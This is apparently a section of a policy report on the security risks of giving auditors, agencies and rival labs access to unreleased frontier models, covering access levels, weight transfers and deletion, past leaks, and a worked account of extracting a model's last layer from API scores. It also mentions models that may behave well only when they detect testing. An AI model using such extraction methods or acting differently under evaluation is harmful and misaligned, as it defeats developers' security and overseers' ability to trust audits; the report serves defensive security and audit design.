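The breaches also differ from weight theft. Many involve criminals who want money and steal far less data than a model contains. The third parties include suppliers of software as well as services, so a breach through a flaw in a purchased product can count as third-party even if the company never gave an outsider access. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the Hacktron break-in, and AI tools may have made such attacks easier since then.

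The figures are more useful for showing how several organizations can be breached at once. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that Verizon treats the breach of Salesloft Drift, a sales chat product, as a textbook case of attackers going through one supplier to reach many of its customers. If a laboratory and its auditors all connected the same product to their systems, a single breach of that product could expose them all.

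Verizon's figures also suggest that the type of partner matters. Espionage was a motive in 33% of breaches in public administration but only 5% in professional services, which would include many auditing firms. Different reporting rules may explain part of the gap, and these percentages don't measure how likely a breach is. But foreign spies would probably already be trying to get into the network of a government agency that received a copy of the weights.

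A laboratory could check for some of these weaknesses before granting access. Only 23% of the third-party organisations in one part of Verizon's data had fully fixed missing or badly secured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) on their cloud accounts. Half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions remained unfixed after almost eight months. The 1% in the example would be a poor fit for a partner that left such flaws open for most of a year, and a laboratory could refuse access until the partner fixed them.

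## What agencies, rival labs and auditors each need and expose

Auditors, government agencies and rival laboratories want unreleased models for different jobs, and each job requires a different kind of access. If a job requires only the model's answers, the developer doesn't have to give access to the weights. Anyone who needs to know how the developer trained the model will learn things that could help a competitor train another.

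| Party and purpose | Least access that serves it | Who might target or tempt it | What it could carry away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor checking for dangers | Queries to a version without safeguards, and a view of the internals for harder questions | Spies and criminals who want its logins, and rival labs that could hire its staff | Ways around the safeguards, and know-how from several labs |
| Agency testing a model before release | Queries, plus details of the safeguards | Foreign intelligence services | Weaknesses in the safeguards, and dangerous answers |
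| Agency using a model in its own work | Private queries over a long period | Foreign intelligence services | Answers, such as newly found flaws in software |
| Rival lab testing a model or using it for defence | Queries | Its own commercial interest | Answers it could train on, and hints about methods |

### Auditors and access levels AL1 to AL3

Auditors check what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold and whether it behaves as its developer claims. Common tests include asking the model for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and looking for signs that it deceives its users. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define three levels of access for such tests, each including everything in the levels below it.

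| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | What the level adds to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries to several versions, including a helpful-only one; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | The developer's standing instructions to the model, topics left out of the training data, how the filters work | Reveals obvious dangers and gives a rough idea of the model's limits |
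| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning, the probability of each possible next word, the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests, settings for the model's tools | Measures behaviour more precisely and brings out hidden abilities |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on staff access | Finds abilities and flaws that the answers may never reveal |

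Even AL1 gives an auditor much more than a customer gets, including a helpful-only version of the model. If the public model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the auditor cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to answer. The helpful-only version would answer if it could. That also makes an auditor's login more attractive to a thief than a customer's, because the thief would not have to get around refusals.

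The extra precision of AL2 matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing it, and would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance. With AL2 access, the auditor can calculate the chance of that exact wording without repeated sampling, by multiplying together the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. The model could express the same content in many other ways, so the auditor still has to decide which answers to check.

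An auditor can fine-tune a model to bring back abilities that safety training had hidden. A thief could do the same with stolen weights, so the test gives the auditor a better idea of what a thief could achieve.

At AL3, gradients show the auditor which changes to a question would most increase the chance of a dangerous answer, which reduces guesswork. Activations can help show whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research, which has raised the related concern that the model may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

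Auditors also need time. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 working days and AL3 allows more, but Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Longer access raises the risk of a leak, but only slightly if the team is small. At the highest leak rate Grimes estimated from exposed secrets, five auditors with a month's access would have about a 0.01% chance of leaking something. That figure covers only leaks by the auditors themselves, deliberate or accidental, and not break-ins to their computers.

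Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak a company's secrets, and say companies could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. They expect interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, confidentiality agreements and practices from other industries to address most of the danger. This is plausible for AL2, since companies have already offered parts of it, such as fine-tuning and word probabilities, but more speculative for AL3, which was still untried.

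### Whether auditors need to see inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that no auditor can properly assess a model from its answers alone.

- **Too many possible questions.** An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter. This makes it easy to miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.
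- **No view of the parts.** A safe answer might come from the model itself or from a filter that blocked a dangerous one. If only the filter is working, the model becomes dangerous as soon as someone removes it.
- **Misleading results.** The auditor's choice of questions can bias the findings. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying problem.
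- **Unreliable explanations.** An auditor who sees only questions and answers may wrongly identify what caused the model to give a particular answer.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that this avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Auditors can easily query an AI system many times and see how it actually behaves, but only for the questions they ask and the version they test. A model that detects a test may also behave differently elsewhere. Queries are therefore enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it cannot.

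The most useful idea for security in the paper by Casper and colleagues is "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model's internals but not copy the weights. In their comparison of auditing techniques, this allows everything that full white-box access does except copying. Deeper audits therefore don't require developers to transfer the weights. An auditor could send its analysis program to the developer's machines and receive only the results, or work inside a secure enclave, an isolated area of a computer.

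Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's code, documents, training data and internal test results. These materials can show an auditor where to look for problems. They also contain much of what a competitor would want to know, and keeping the weights on the developer's machines does not protect these materials.

### The RUSI Access–Risk Matrix

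The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, has tried to rate the risks of each kind of access. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. In all, 39 experts took part, including people from AI companies, evaluation groups and governments. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates eight types of access against eight kinds of harm. The table gives the ratings most relevant to theft and leaks.

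| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
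| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |
| Computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A high rating means that the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the harm meaningfully easier. Neither rating estimates how often the harm will happen. For example, an auditor who reads a model's internals under close supervision might be very unlikely to steal the model, but the rating would still be high.

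Hurel and colleagues' medium rating for theft through queries mainly reflects distillation, which they count as model theft and list as the main danger from queries. Their high rating for reading internals refers to theft of the weights themselves. The risk of weight theft therefore differs by more than one step on their three-step scale between an auditor with a query interface and one who can read the weights.

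For most purposes, the matrix gives the worst ratings to the power to change a model. Someone with that power could remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor that would affect every later user. Auditors need some of this power for fine-tuning, but they can fine-tune a separate copy that stays on the developer's machines and is never deployed.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "merely indicative" and base them on expert judgement, published research and reported incidents. Some of the threats are hypothetical. The views are the authors' own, but Google supported the project, and AI companies have an interest in how dangerous outside access appears. Some ratings are also hard to interpret. For example, access to the computers that run a model gets only a medium rating for theft, although the weights are on those computers. The ratings are a reasonable checklist for planning an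 audit, but a company could not put them into the probability formula.

RUSI also uses the labels AL1 to AL3 differently from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. In RUSI's version, AL3 includes full access to the weights, while in the original an AL3 auditor might see activations and gradients through an interface without getting the weights themselves. Access to the model's unedited reasoning falls under AL1 in the original and AL2 in RUSI's version. A contract for "AL3 access" that didn't define the term could leave the company and the auditor expecting very different kinds of access.

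### How know-how leaks through people

An auditor who cannot copy the weights may still learn valuable algorithmic insights. For RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025, consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal such insights. Most of these also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, including drawing information out of people in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The experts were most worried about spying through people, and thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones.

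A laboratory can search an auditor's laptop and take back its documents, but it cannot erase what the auditor remembers. Even the idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, is simple enough for one expert to explain to another over the phone.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has enough computers, data and skilled engineers to use it.

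The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know an insight, so it depends on how much auditors learn as well as how many of them there are. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, the lowest of which involves a few weeks of queries and limited private information. At the next level, the audit lasts for months, and auditors see records of how the company allocates its computers, read its unredacted safety arguments and interview staff in several departments. They would almost certainly learn something about how the company builds its models.

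An auditor who serves several laboratories can carry this knowledge between them, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out, and may do so without meaning to. Suppose an auditor learns at one company that a certain kind of training data causes a model to deceive its users. At the next company, the auditor might ask whether the developers have checked for that problem, and the question alone would tell them what to look for. This leak might make the second company's model safer, but a question about an unusual training method could give away a commercial advantage in the same way.

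Companies could require the auditor to use a separate team for each company. This would limit leaks, but it would take more people and lose one benefit of an outside auditor, the ability to compare companies. A cheaper precaution is to tell auditors only what they need to know for a particular test. Someone checking whether a model can design a virus needs to know which biology texts the developer removed from the training data, but probably not how the developer made training faster.

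### Government agencies

Two government institutes already test frontier models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers. In 2025 the government refocused the center's work on national security.

These institutes need much the same access as private auditors. For some tests of safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their filters, the scores the filters assigned to questions and answers, and lists of known weaknesses. Testers can use this information to concentrate on where a filter is most likely to fail, and so could a foreign spy who obtained it. This would not expose the weights, but it would help the spy misuse the model until the company fixed the weaknesses.

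Unlike most private auditors, an agency may want to ask a model questions based on classified information, such as how a particular weapon works, without letting the company see them. Sometimes it can use unclassified questions of similar difficulty instead. If those aren't good enough, it will want deeper access through a private connection or a copy of the weights on its own computers, which creates a much larger risk.

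Agencies may also want to use an unreleased model in their own work, for instance to find flaws in government software before foreign hackers do. They need only query access for this, but the exposure grows because more people need access for longer. Five hundred analysts with access for a year have 600 times as many person-years of access as ten testers with access for a month. If each person-year carried the same risk, the expected number of leaks would also be 600 times as high. The analysts would probably have security clearances and could use a version with more safeguards, so the real difference might be smaller.

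RUSI's ratings are of little use for judging the threat that foreign intelligence services pose to agencies, because Hurel and colleagues left out government regulators and considered only private evaluators and independent researchers. A government institute might be better protected than a small auditing firm, since it can draw on the country's security services. It might also be a more attractive target, because one break-in could reveal the weaknesses of every company's models and the government's view of them.

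### Rival laboratories

Rival laboratories have the skills to test one another's models and already work with the same kinds of secrets. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the tests. This showed that rivals can test each other's models through queries, without exchanging weights. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to reveal an ability the other did not know about.

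Access to Mythos Preview went further, because Anthropic had not made the model generally available. Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models, were among Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. They also make software that billions of people use, so there was a strong defensive reason to let them look for flaws in that software before attackers could. They needed only to query the model, but doing so could still show them how good it was and which tasks it did best, and so where their own research was behind.

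Unlike the other parties, a rival lab can benefit directly from what it learns, so a leak to it can do harm even if nobody breaks into it or bribes its staff. Hurel and colleagues list competitors among the main threats for both model theft and rebuilding a model from know-how. Work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggests why even a small leak to a rival could matter so much: the rival already has the computers and engineers to use a stolen method, while a criminal group would probably have to sell it. A rival could also train its own model on the host model's answers, a technique called distillation, though it would have to get past the host's limits and monitoring and risk a lawsuit if caught.

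A rival may be fairly safe against outside thieves because it has valuable weights of its own to protect and probably spends more on security than a small auditing firm. If OpenAI and Anthropic are both close to SL3, giving one of them a login to the other's model would not add an obviously weaker target. The greater danger is that the rival's employees will misuse their legitimate access. A company can reduce this risk by admitting only the rival's safety or security staff and keeping them away from the people who train models, but it would have to trust the rival to enforce the separation.

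If access is meant to stop one company from gaining too much power, as Forethought proposes, being able to query the model may not be enough. The host can withdraw a login at any time, and a company that wanted to seize power would have a strong reason to do so. A rival with its own copy of the weights would not lose access this way, but it could also retrain the model and study how it works. A host that neither company controls might be a middle option, though its security would matter as much as either company's.

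### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out duties for AI companies to give outside evaluators access to their most capable models and to guard those models against theft. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

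Companies that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's most serious risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. In return, they must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

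The Code does not define adequate access precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum, AL2 as the current state of the art and AL3 as more experimental. Yet activations and gradients, which the Code gives as examples, belong mostly to AL3. A company and an evaluator could therefore both cite the Code in good faith and disagree about whether the evaluator should have access to the model's internals.

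Each company must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and put suitable protections in place. It must explain to the EU's AI Office how these protections compare with relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights. The Code does not require a particular level on RAND's scale, and companies can replace many of the listed protections with others that achieve the same purpose.

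As written, the two duties are compatible. The European Commission allows companies to provide access for tests after a model's release through an interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, and to apply stricter security to more dangerous versions. None of these arrangements requires a company to hand over the weights, and companies could also use the same arrangements before release.

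The duties could still conflict in practice when an evaluator wants to take data away. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). At two bytes per number, the activations would take up about 3.3 megabytes per token, or 3.3 terabytes for a million tokens. That is comparable to the size of a frontier model's weights, so an egress limit strict enough to stop a theft of the weights would also stop the evaluator from downloading the activations. The company could resolve this by letting the evaluator analyse the activations on the company's machines and take away only the results.

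A company could also use security as an excuse, by setting requirements that no small evaluator can meet and then reporting that it found nobody suitable. The Code offers some protection by requiring companies to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators who test models after release, and to tell the AI Office what access evaluators received before release. The Commission can also demand access to a model itself, a power that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates from 2 August 2026. If the Commission used that power, its own security would matter too.

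Timing is the larger problem for unreleased models. The security duty covers a model's whole life, including its development, but the full risk assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. The lighter checks that come earlier do not have to follow the Code's rules on outside evaluators. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without any clear duty to let an outsider examine it, even though it must protect the model from theft throughout.

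## Giving another party a copy of the weights

To give another party a copy of its weights, a company has to suspend one of its best protections against theft, the egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND suggests, for example, a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a server on which researchers run their own code. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. An authorized transfer takes minutes or days, so someone at the company must be able to lift the limit. An insider, or a thief with that person's login, could lift it to steal the weights.

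### From export to deletion

A transfer has six steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. The company exports the weights. Its staff make a copy, encrypt it and record who approved it. At SL3, RAND wants several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and would let no more than 20 people make copies at all. One of the 20 could make an extra copy, or an unencrypted working file could stay behind on the machine that prepared the export.
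2. The copy travels to the recipient. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, or couriers can carry it on drives. A stolen drive is useless to a thief who lacks the key, so the key should travel separately. If the same courier carries both, encryption adds little.
3. The recipient stores the copy. Even SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, never on laptops, with the encryption keys in a secure key management system. An automatic backup can undo this by putting another copy on a less protected machine.
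4. Engineers load the weights onto chips. If the recipient's chips differ from the developer's, the engineers may have to convert the weights to another format, which can leave temporary files behind. The weights are also usually unencrypted while the model runs. In January 2024 researchers revealed a flaw in some graphics chips that let one program read what another had left in memory, possibly including weights.
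5. The recipient maintains the system. At SL3, production systems should get critical security fixes within seven days. If the network has no internet connection, staff have to carry each fix in, and the drive they use can carry malicious software too. Each new version of the model means repeating the first four steps.
6. The recipient deletes the weights, along with every backup, converted file and retired drive that contains them. One forgotten copy is enough for a thief.

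The company controls the export and can supervise the journey. After that it depends on the recipient's staff.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

Even if a recipient proves that a particular drive is blank, it cannot prove in the same way that no other drive holds a copy of the weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Records of who copied what can reduce the doubt, but only if nobody bypassed the recording.

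Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data, and they make the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible. Such a clause gives the company grounds to sue if a leftover copy is discovered, but it doesn't help the company find one. Their Access–Risk Matrix treats access that outlasts its agreed term as a separate risk but doesn't rate it for evaluators who can read a model's weights, even though a forgotten copy remains usable for as long as the drive holding it works.

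Destroying the encryption key at the end is more reliable than searching for files to delete, because it makes every encrypted copy useless, including backups. It fails if someone kept the key or saved a decrypted version. Confidential computing could make saving a decrypted version harder by preventing staff from accessing the decrypted weights.

Checking is even harder when the recipient is a government agency. The agency may not let the company's engineers inspect a secret site, and drives that have held classified data generally cannot leave the site. If the agency has trained its copy further on secret information, the altered weights may contain traces of it. The company then cannot get the copy back and has to take the agency's word that it has been deleted.

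The number of deletions also grows quickly. If a company sends each of five partners a new model every three months, after two years it will have made 40 transfers, and the partners should have deleted 35 old copies and kept five current ones. If each deletion had a 1% chance of leaving a usable copy somewhere, the chance that at least one remained would be about 30%. The 1% is only a guess, but the example shows why a company with several partners needs a deletion routine from the start.

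### RAND's advice to hold few copies

From SL2 upwards, RAND considers it critical to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems that the company controls and monitors. Many other protections depend on this, since a company cannot monitor copies it doesn't know about. At SL3, the weights should be in a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers should not be able to copy them.

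Most of a developer's security, including guards, locks, monitoring software and trained staff, protects only the data centre where it is in place, so a partner that receives a copy of the weights has to build its own. The SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy them. If a partner applied the same limits at its own site, the number of people with each kind of access could double. The benchmarks also call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a laboratory with four layers sends its model to a partner with two, a thief can steal the model by getting through the partner's two layers.

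Thieves and passers-by have often found sensitive data in places that the main defences did not cover. RAND gives the example of a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In 2017 someone from Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted memory stick in a London street. It contained patrol details, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

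A model's size gives less protection against theft than it seems to, because the weights can be compressed. RAND warns that a model can still work fairly well with four bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a thief could shrink a one-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The recipient may compress the weights anyway, to run the model on fewer chips.

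In a talk on data centre security, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. An agency with good security could protect a model better than that, but its copy would still add to the risk unless the company also deleted its own poorly secured copies.

RAND's SL3 benchmark also requires that no third-party service have access to the weights. Read strictly, this would forbid most transfers. But RAND also lists a separate organisation running the model on its own premises as one of the settings that need protection, so it evidently expected some transfers. A reasonable compromise is to treat the recipient's site as part of the company's own system, applying the same rules there and counting its copies with the company's own.

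### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. By early March the full model was on BitTorrent, a network whose users pass files directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Hurel and colleagues class the case as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors together with inadequate protection. That describes Meta's part in the leak, but whoever uploaded the files probably meant to make them public.

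In June 2023, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download. It is hard to judge how much the leak harmed Meta, because the company soon chose to give away a better model.

The second leaked model was based on Llama 2, which the French company Mistral had retrained so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. In January 2024 it appeared on the message board 4chan as an unknown model called Miqu, and some users suspected that Mistral had put it there on purpose. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

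The leaked version was quantised, meaning its weights were stored with fewer bits to make the file smaller. A model with 70 billion weights at four bits each takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The leaked version also had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy to the customer who received it. The watermark did not stop the leak, and the model was already circulating by the time Mensch explained what had happened.

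Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", but it was still valuable. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests the model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best downloadable model at the time. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4.

In both cases, the company had sent complete weights to people outside its control, and one careless or disloyal recipient was enough to leak them without anyone breaking into the developer. If the recipients had only been able to send queries, they would have had no file to post. But both companies were unusually relaxed about sharing, and nobody has counted the transfers that ended without a leak. The two cases are good evidence against sending weights to loosely supervised researchers and customers, but much weaker evidence against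 sending them to a guarded government site.

### Copies on clouds and at Los Alamos

The weights of many frontier models are already on machines the developer does not own. OpenAI has long used Microsoft's data centres, and Anthropic's models run on Amazon's and Google's clouds. The cloud company owns the building and the chips and employs the technicians. If the weights are encrypted and only the AI company has the key, the host cannot read the stored file. But while the model is running, someone with enough control over the machine may be able to read the weights from memory.

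For SL3, RAND accepts cloud storage only if the network is reserved for sensitive data and the AI company shares the machines with no other customer, so an ordinary rented server would not qualify. Large hosts employ many security specialists, but they still make mistakes large enough to matter for model weights. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and backups of employees' computers, because an access token gave access to more than it should have.

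Governments have copies too. In 2024 Microsoft made GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install a reasoning model on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers.

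In May 2025 OpenAI's representatives brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. At first scientists used the model for many kinds of research. The laboratory's supercomputer, Venado, then moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 would help with national security work there, such as studying ageing plutonium.

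Researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share the system. They type in questions much as the public does with ChatGPT, so most of them don't need access to the weights. For them, this is remote inference with the government as host. Only the much smaller group that runs the machine could copy the model.

The published accounts describe the armed escort and the isolated network, but not who at Los Alamos may copy the weights, whether OpenAI can inspect the system, or when the laboratory must delete the model. Deletion will become an issue fairly soon, because supercomputers there now last only three to five years and Venado dates from 2024. Vox also reported plans for two more machines designed for AI, one for weapons research and one for less secret work. If each received its own copy of the weights, Los Alamos would have three sites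 to protect.

OpenAI had already released o3 to the public when the briefcases carrying its weights arrived at Los Alamos. A thief would still have gained a copy that OpenAI couldn't monitor, but not early access to a model its rivals had never seen. This case shows that a company will give closed weights to a government, but not whether it would do so with an unreleased model.

### Agencies as keepers of secrets

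The best-known evidence against trusting agencies is the NSA's loss of its hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly known about for years. Other attackers used it in WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and in NotPetya, which did more than $10 billion of damage. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

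In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of CIA files. The files showed that the agency could break into iPhones and Android phones, the main computer operating systems, several makes of router and the leading web browsers. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of leaking them.

The public learned of both losses because someone chose to publish. In another case in RAND's catalogue, Chinese hackers obtained an NSA exploit known as EpMe and were using it at least four years before anyone discovered it. That case is more worrying because a foreign state that stole weights would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

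Hacking tools are easier to lose than weights. They are small, and an agency can use them only by sending them to its targets' computers, where the targets may capture them, whereas a model can be used while its weights stay in one room. However, software companies can repair the flaws that a leaked tool exploits, as Microsoft did with EternalBlue, but no such repair can stop a stolen model from working.

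Several facts suggest that the agencies could protect the weights well. RAND's benchmark for SL5 is protection equal to that of the most closely held Top Secret information, and RAND expects AI companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. Thiergart doubts that the industry could simply copy government practice, because clearances take too long, strict division of information would slow research, and few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Los Alamos is already in the desert and has cleared staff and guarded buildings. Few of the millions of Americans with security clearances are known to have spied.

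An air gap, the complete separation of a network from the internet, helps a great deal but can be crossed. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that had crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, all apparently made by states. Many operated for years before anyone noticed. One expert told RAND that Secret and Top Secret networks had about 300 unintended communications a year with the outside. Attackers may also cause a fault on purpose, hoping staff will connect an outside device to repair it.

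Most of these openings are probably too brief or too slow for an attacker to copy out a whole model, since one terabyte would take more than two hours even at a gigabit a second. An attacker could still use them to send in instructions or take out an encryption key. An insider with a portable drive can bypass the air gap and might remove a large amount of data over time, as the contractor Harold Martin allegedly did with 50 terabytes.

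Security also varies widely across government. A nuclear laboratory with an isolated network is likely to protect weights better than a commercial partner, and perhaps better than an AI company that has not fully reached SL3. An ordinary civilian office may do worse than the partner or the AI company. The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, suffered what RAND calls the largest breach of US federal data in history, probably after someone tricked staff into giving up their logins.

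### When a transfer is hard to avoid

Some users need a copy of the weights on their own machines because they cannot send their data to the developer. Scientists at Los Alamos cannot send nuclear test data over the internet to a company, and a classified network would lose much of its protection if it opened a connection to reach a chatbot. An agency that wants to test a model with classified questions has the same problem if it has no harmless substitutes for them.

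Several agencies can still share one copy by sending queries over a classified network to a single government host. That would create one new site to protect, rather than the five needed if five agencies each ran the model in their own building. This is close to what the three nuclear laboratories do with Venado, and it follows RAND's advice as far as a transfer can. A single host is a more valuable target, and agencies may not want their most secret questions on the same machine, but separate sites would each need a good security team.

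Most outside tests of unreleased models don't require giving the auditor a copy of the weights. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can design a virus can usually query it or analyze its internals on the developer's premises. The test may last only a few weeks, and the developer may replace the model with a newer version during that time. An auditor who had received a copy would then have to delete it and dismantle the secure site that held it, though the model was already out of date.

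## What can be copied through a model's answers

In remote inference, the user's program sends text to the host's machines, which split it into tokens and run them through the model. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software on the host turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The user normally receives only the finished text.

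A model's answers depend on its weights but carry very little information about them. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token in an answer can convey at most about 17 bits. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so even at that maximum rate, conveying them all would take about 480 billion tokens, or 480 million answers of 750 words. Ordinary answers convey far less than the maximum, because many different sets of weights would produce the same sentence.

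### How output scores reveal the last layer

Some interfaces return scores or probabilities as well as text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could use these numbers to work out a small part of a commercial model's weights.

Just before it scores the next token, a language model has reduced the text so far to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, h. The last layer has one row of h weights for every token in the vocabulary, and

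scores = last layer × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths from 4,096 to 8,192. The 32,000 scores, one for each token, are therefore computed from at most 8,192 numbers, so they cannot all vary independently.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the rows of its last layer are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A hidden state (a, b) then produces the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

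| Query | Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible to the attacker) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. Every later list will also be a mixture of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the width is two. The attacker can also learn how the rows of the last layer relate to one another, because in every list the third score is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. But the attacker cannot find the exact weights, because the scores would be the same if every weight in the last layer were twice as large and every hidden state half as large.

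Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six models with public weights. For Pythia 1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the number of independent lists rose with each query up to about 2,048 and then stopped rising. In five of the six cases, their estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 and discovered that the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

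Commercial interfaces did not show complete lists of scores. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could push four unlikely tokens into the top five, compare them with a fifth token, and work through the vocabulary four tokens at a time. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested this on five of its models.

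| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One such fix is to stop users from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Others are to add noise to the scores or remove the adjustment option.

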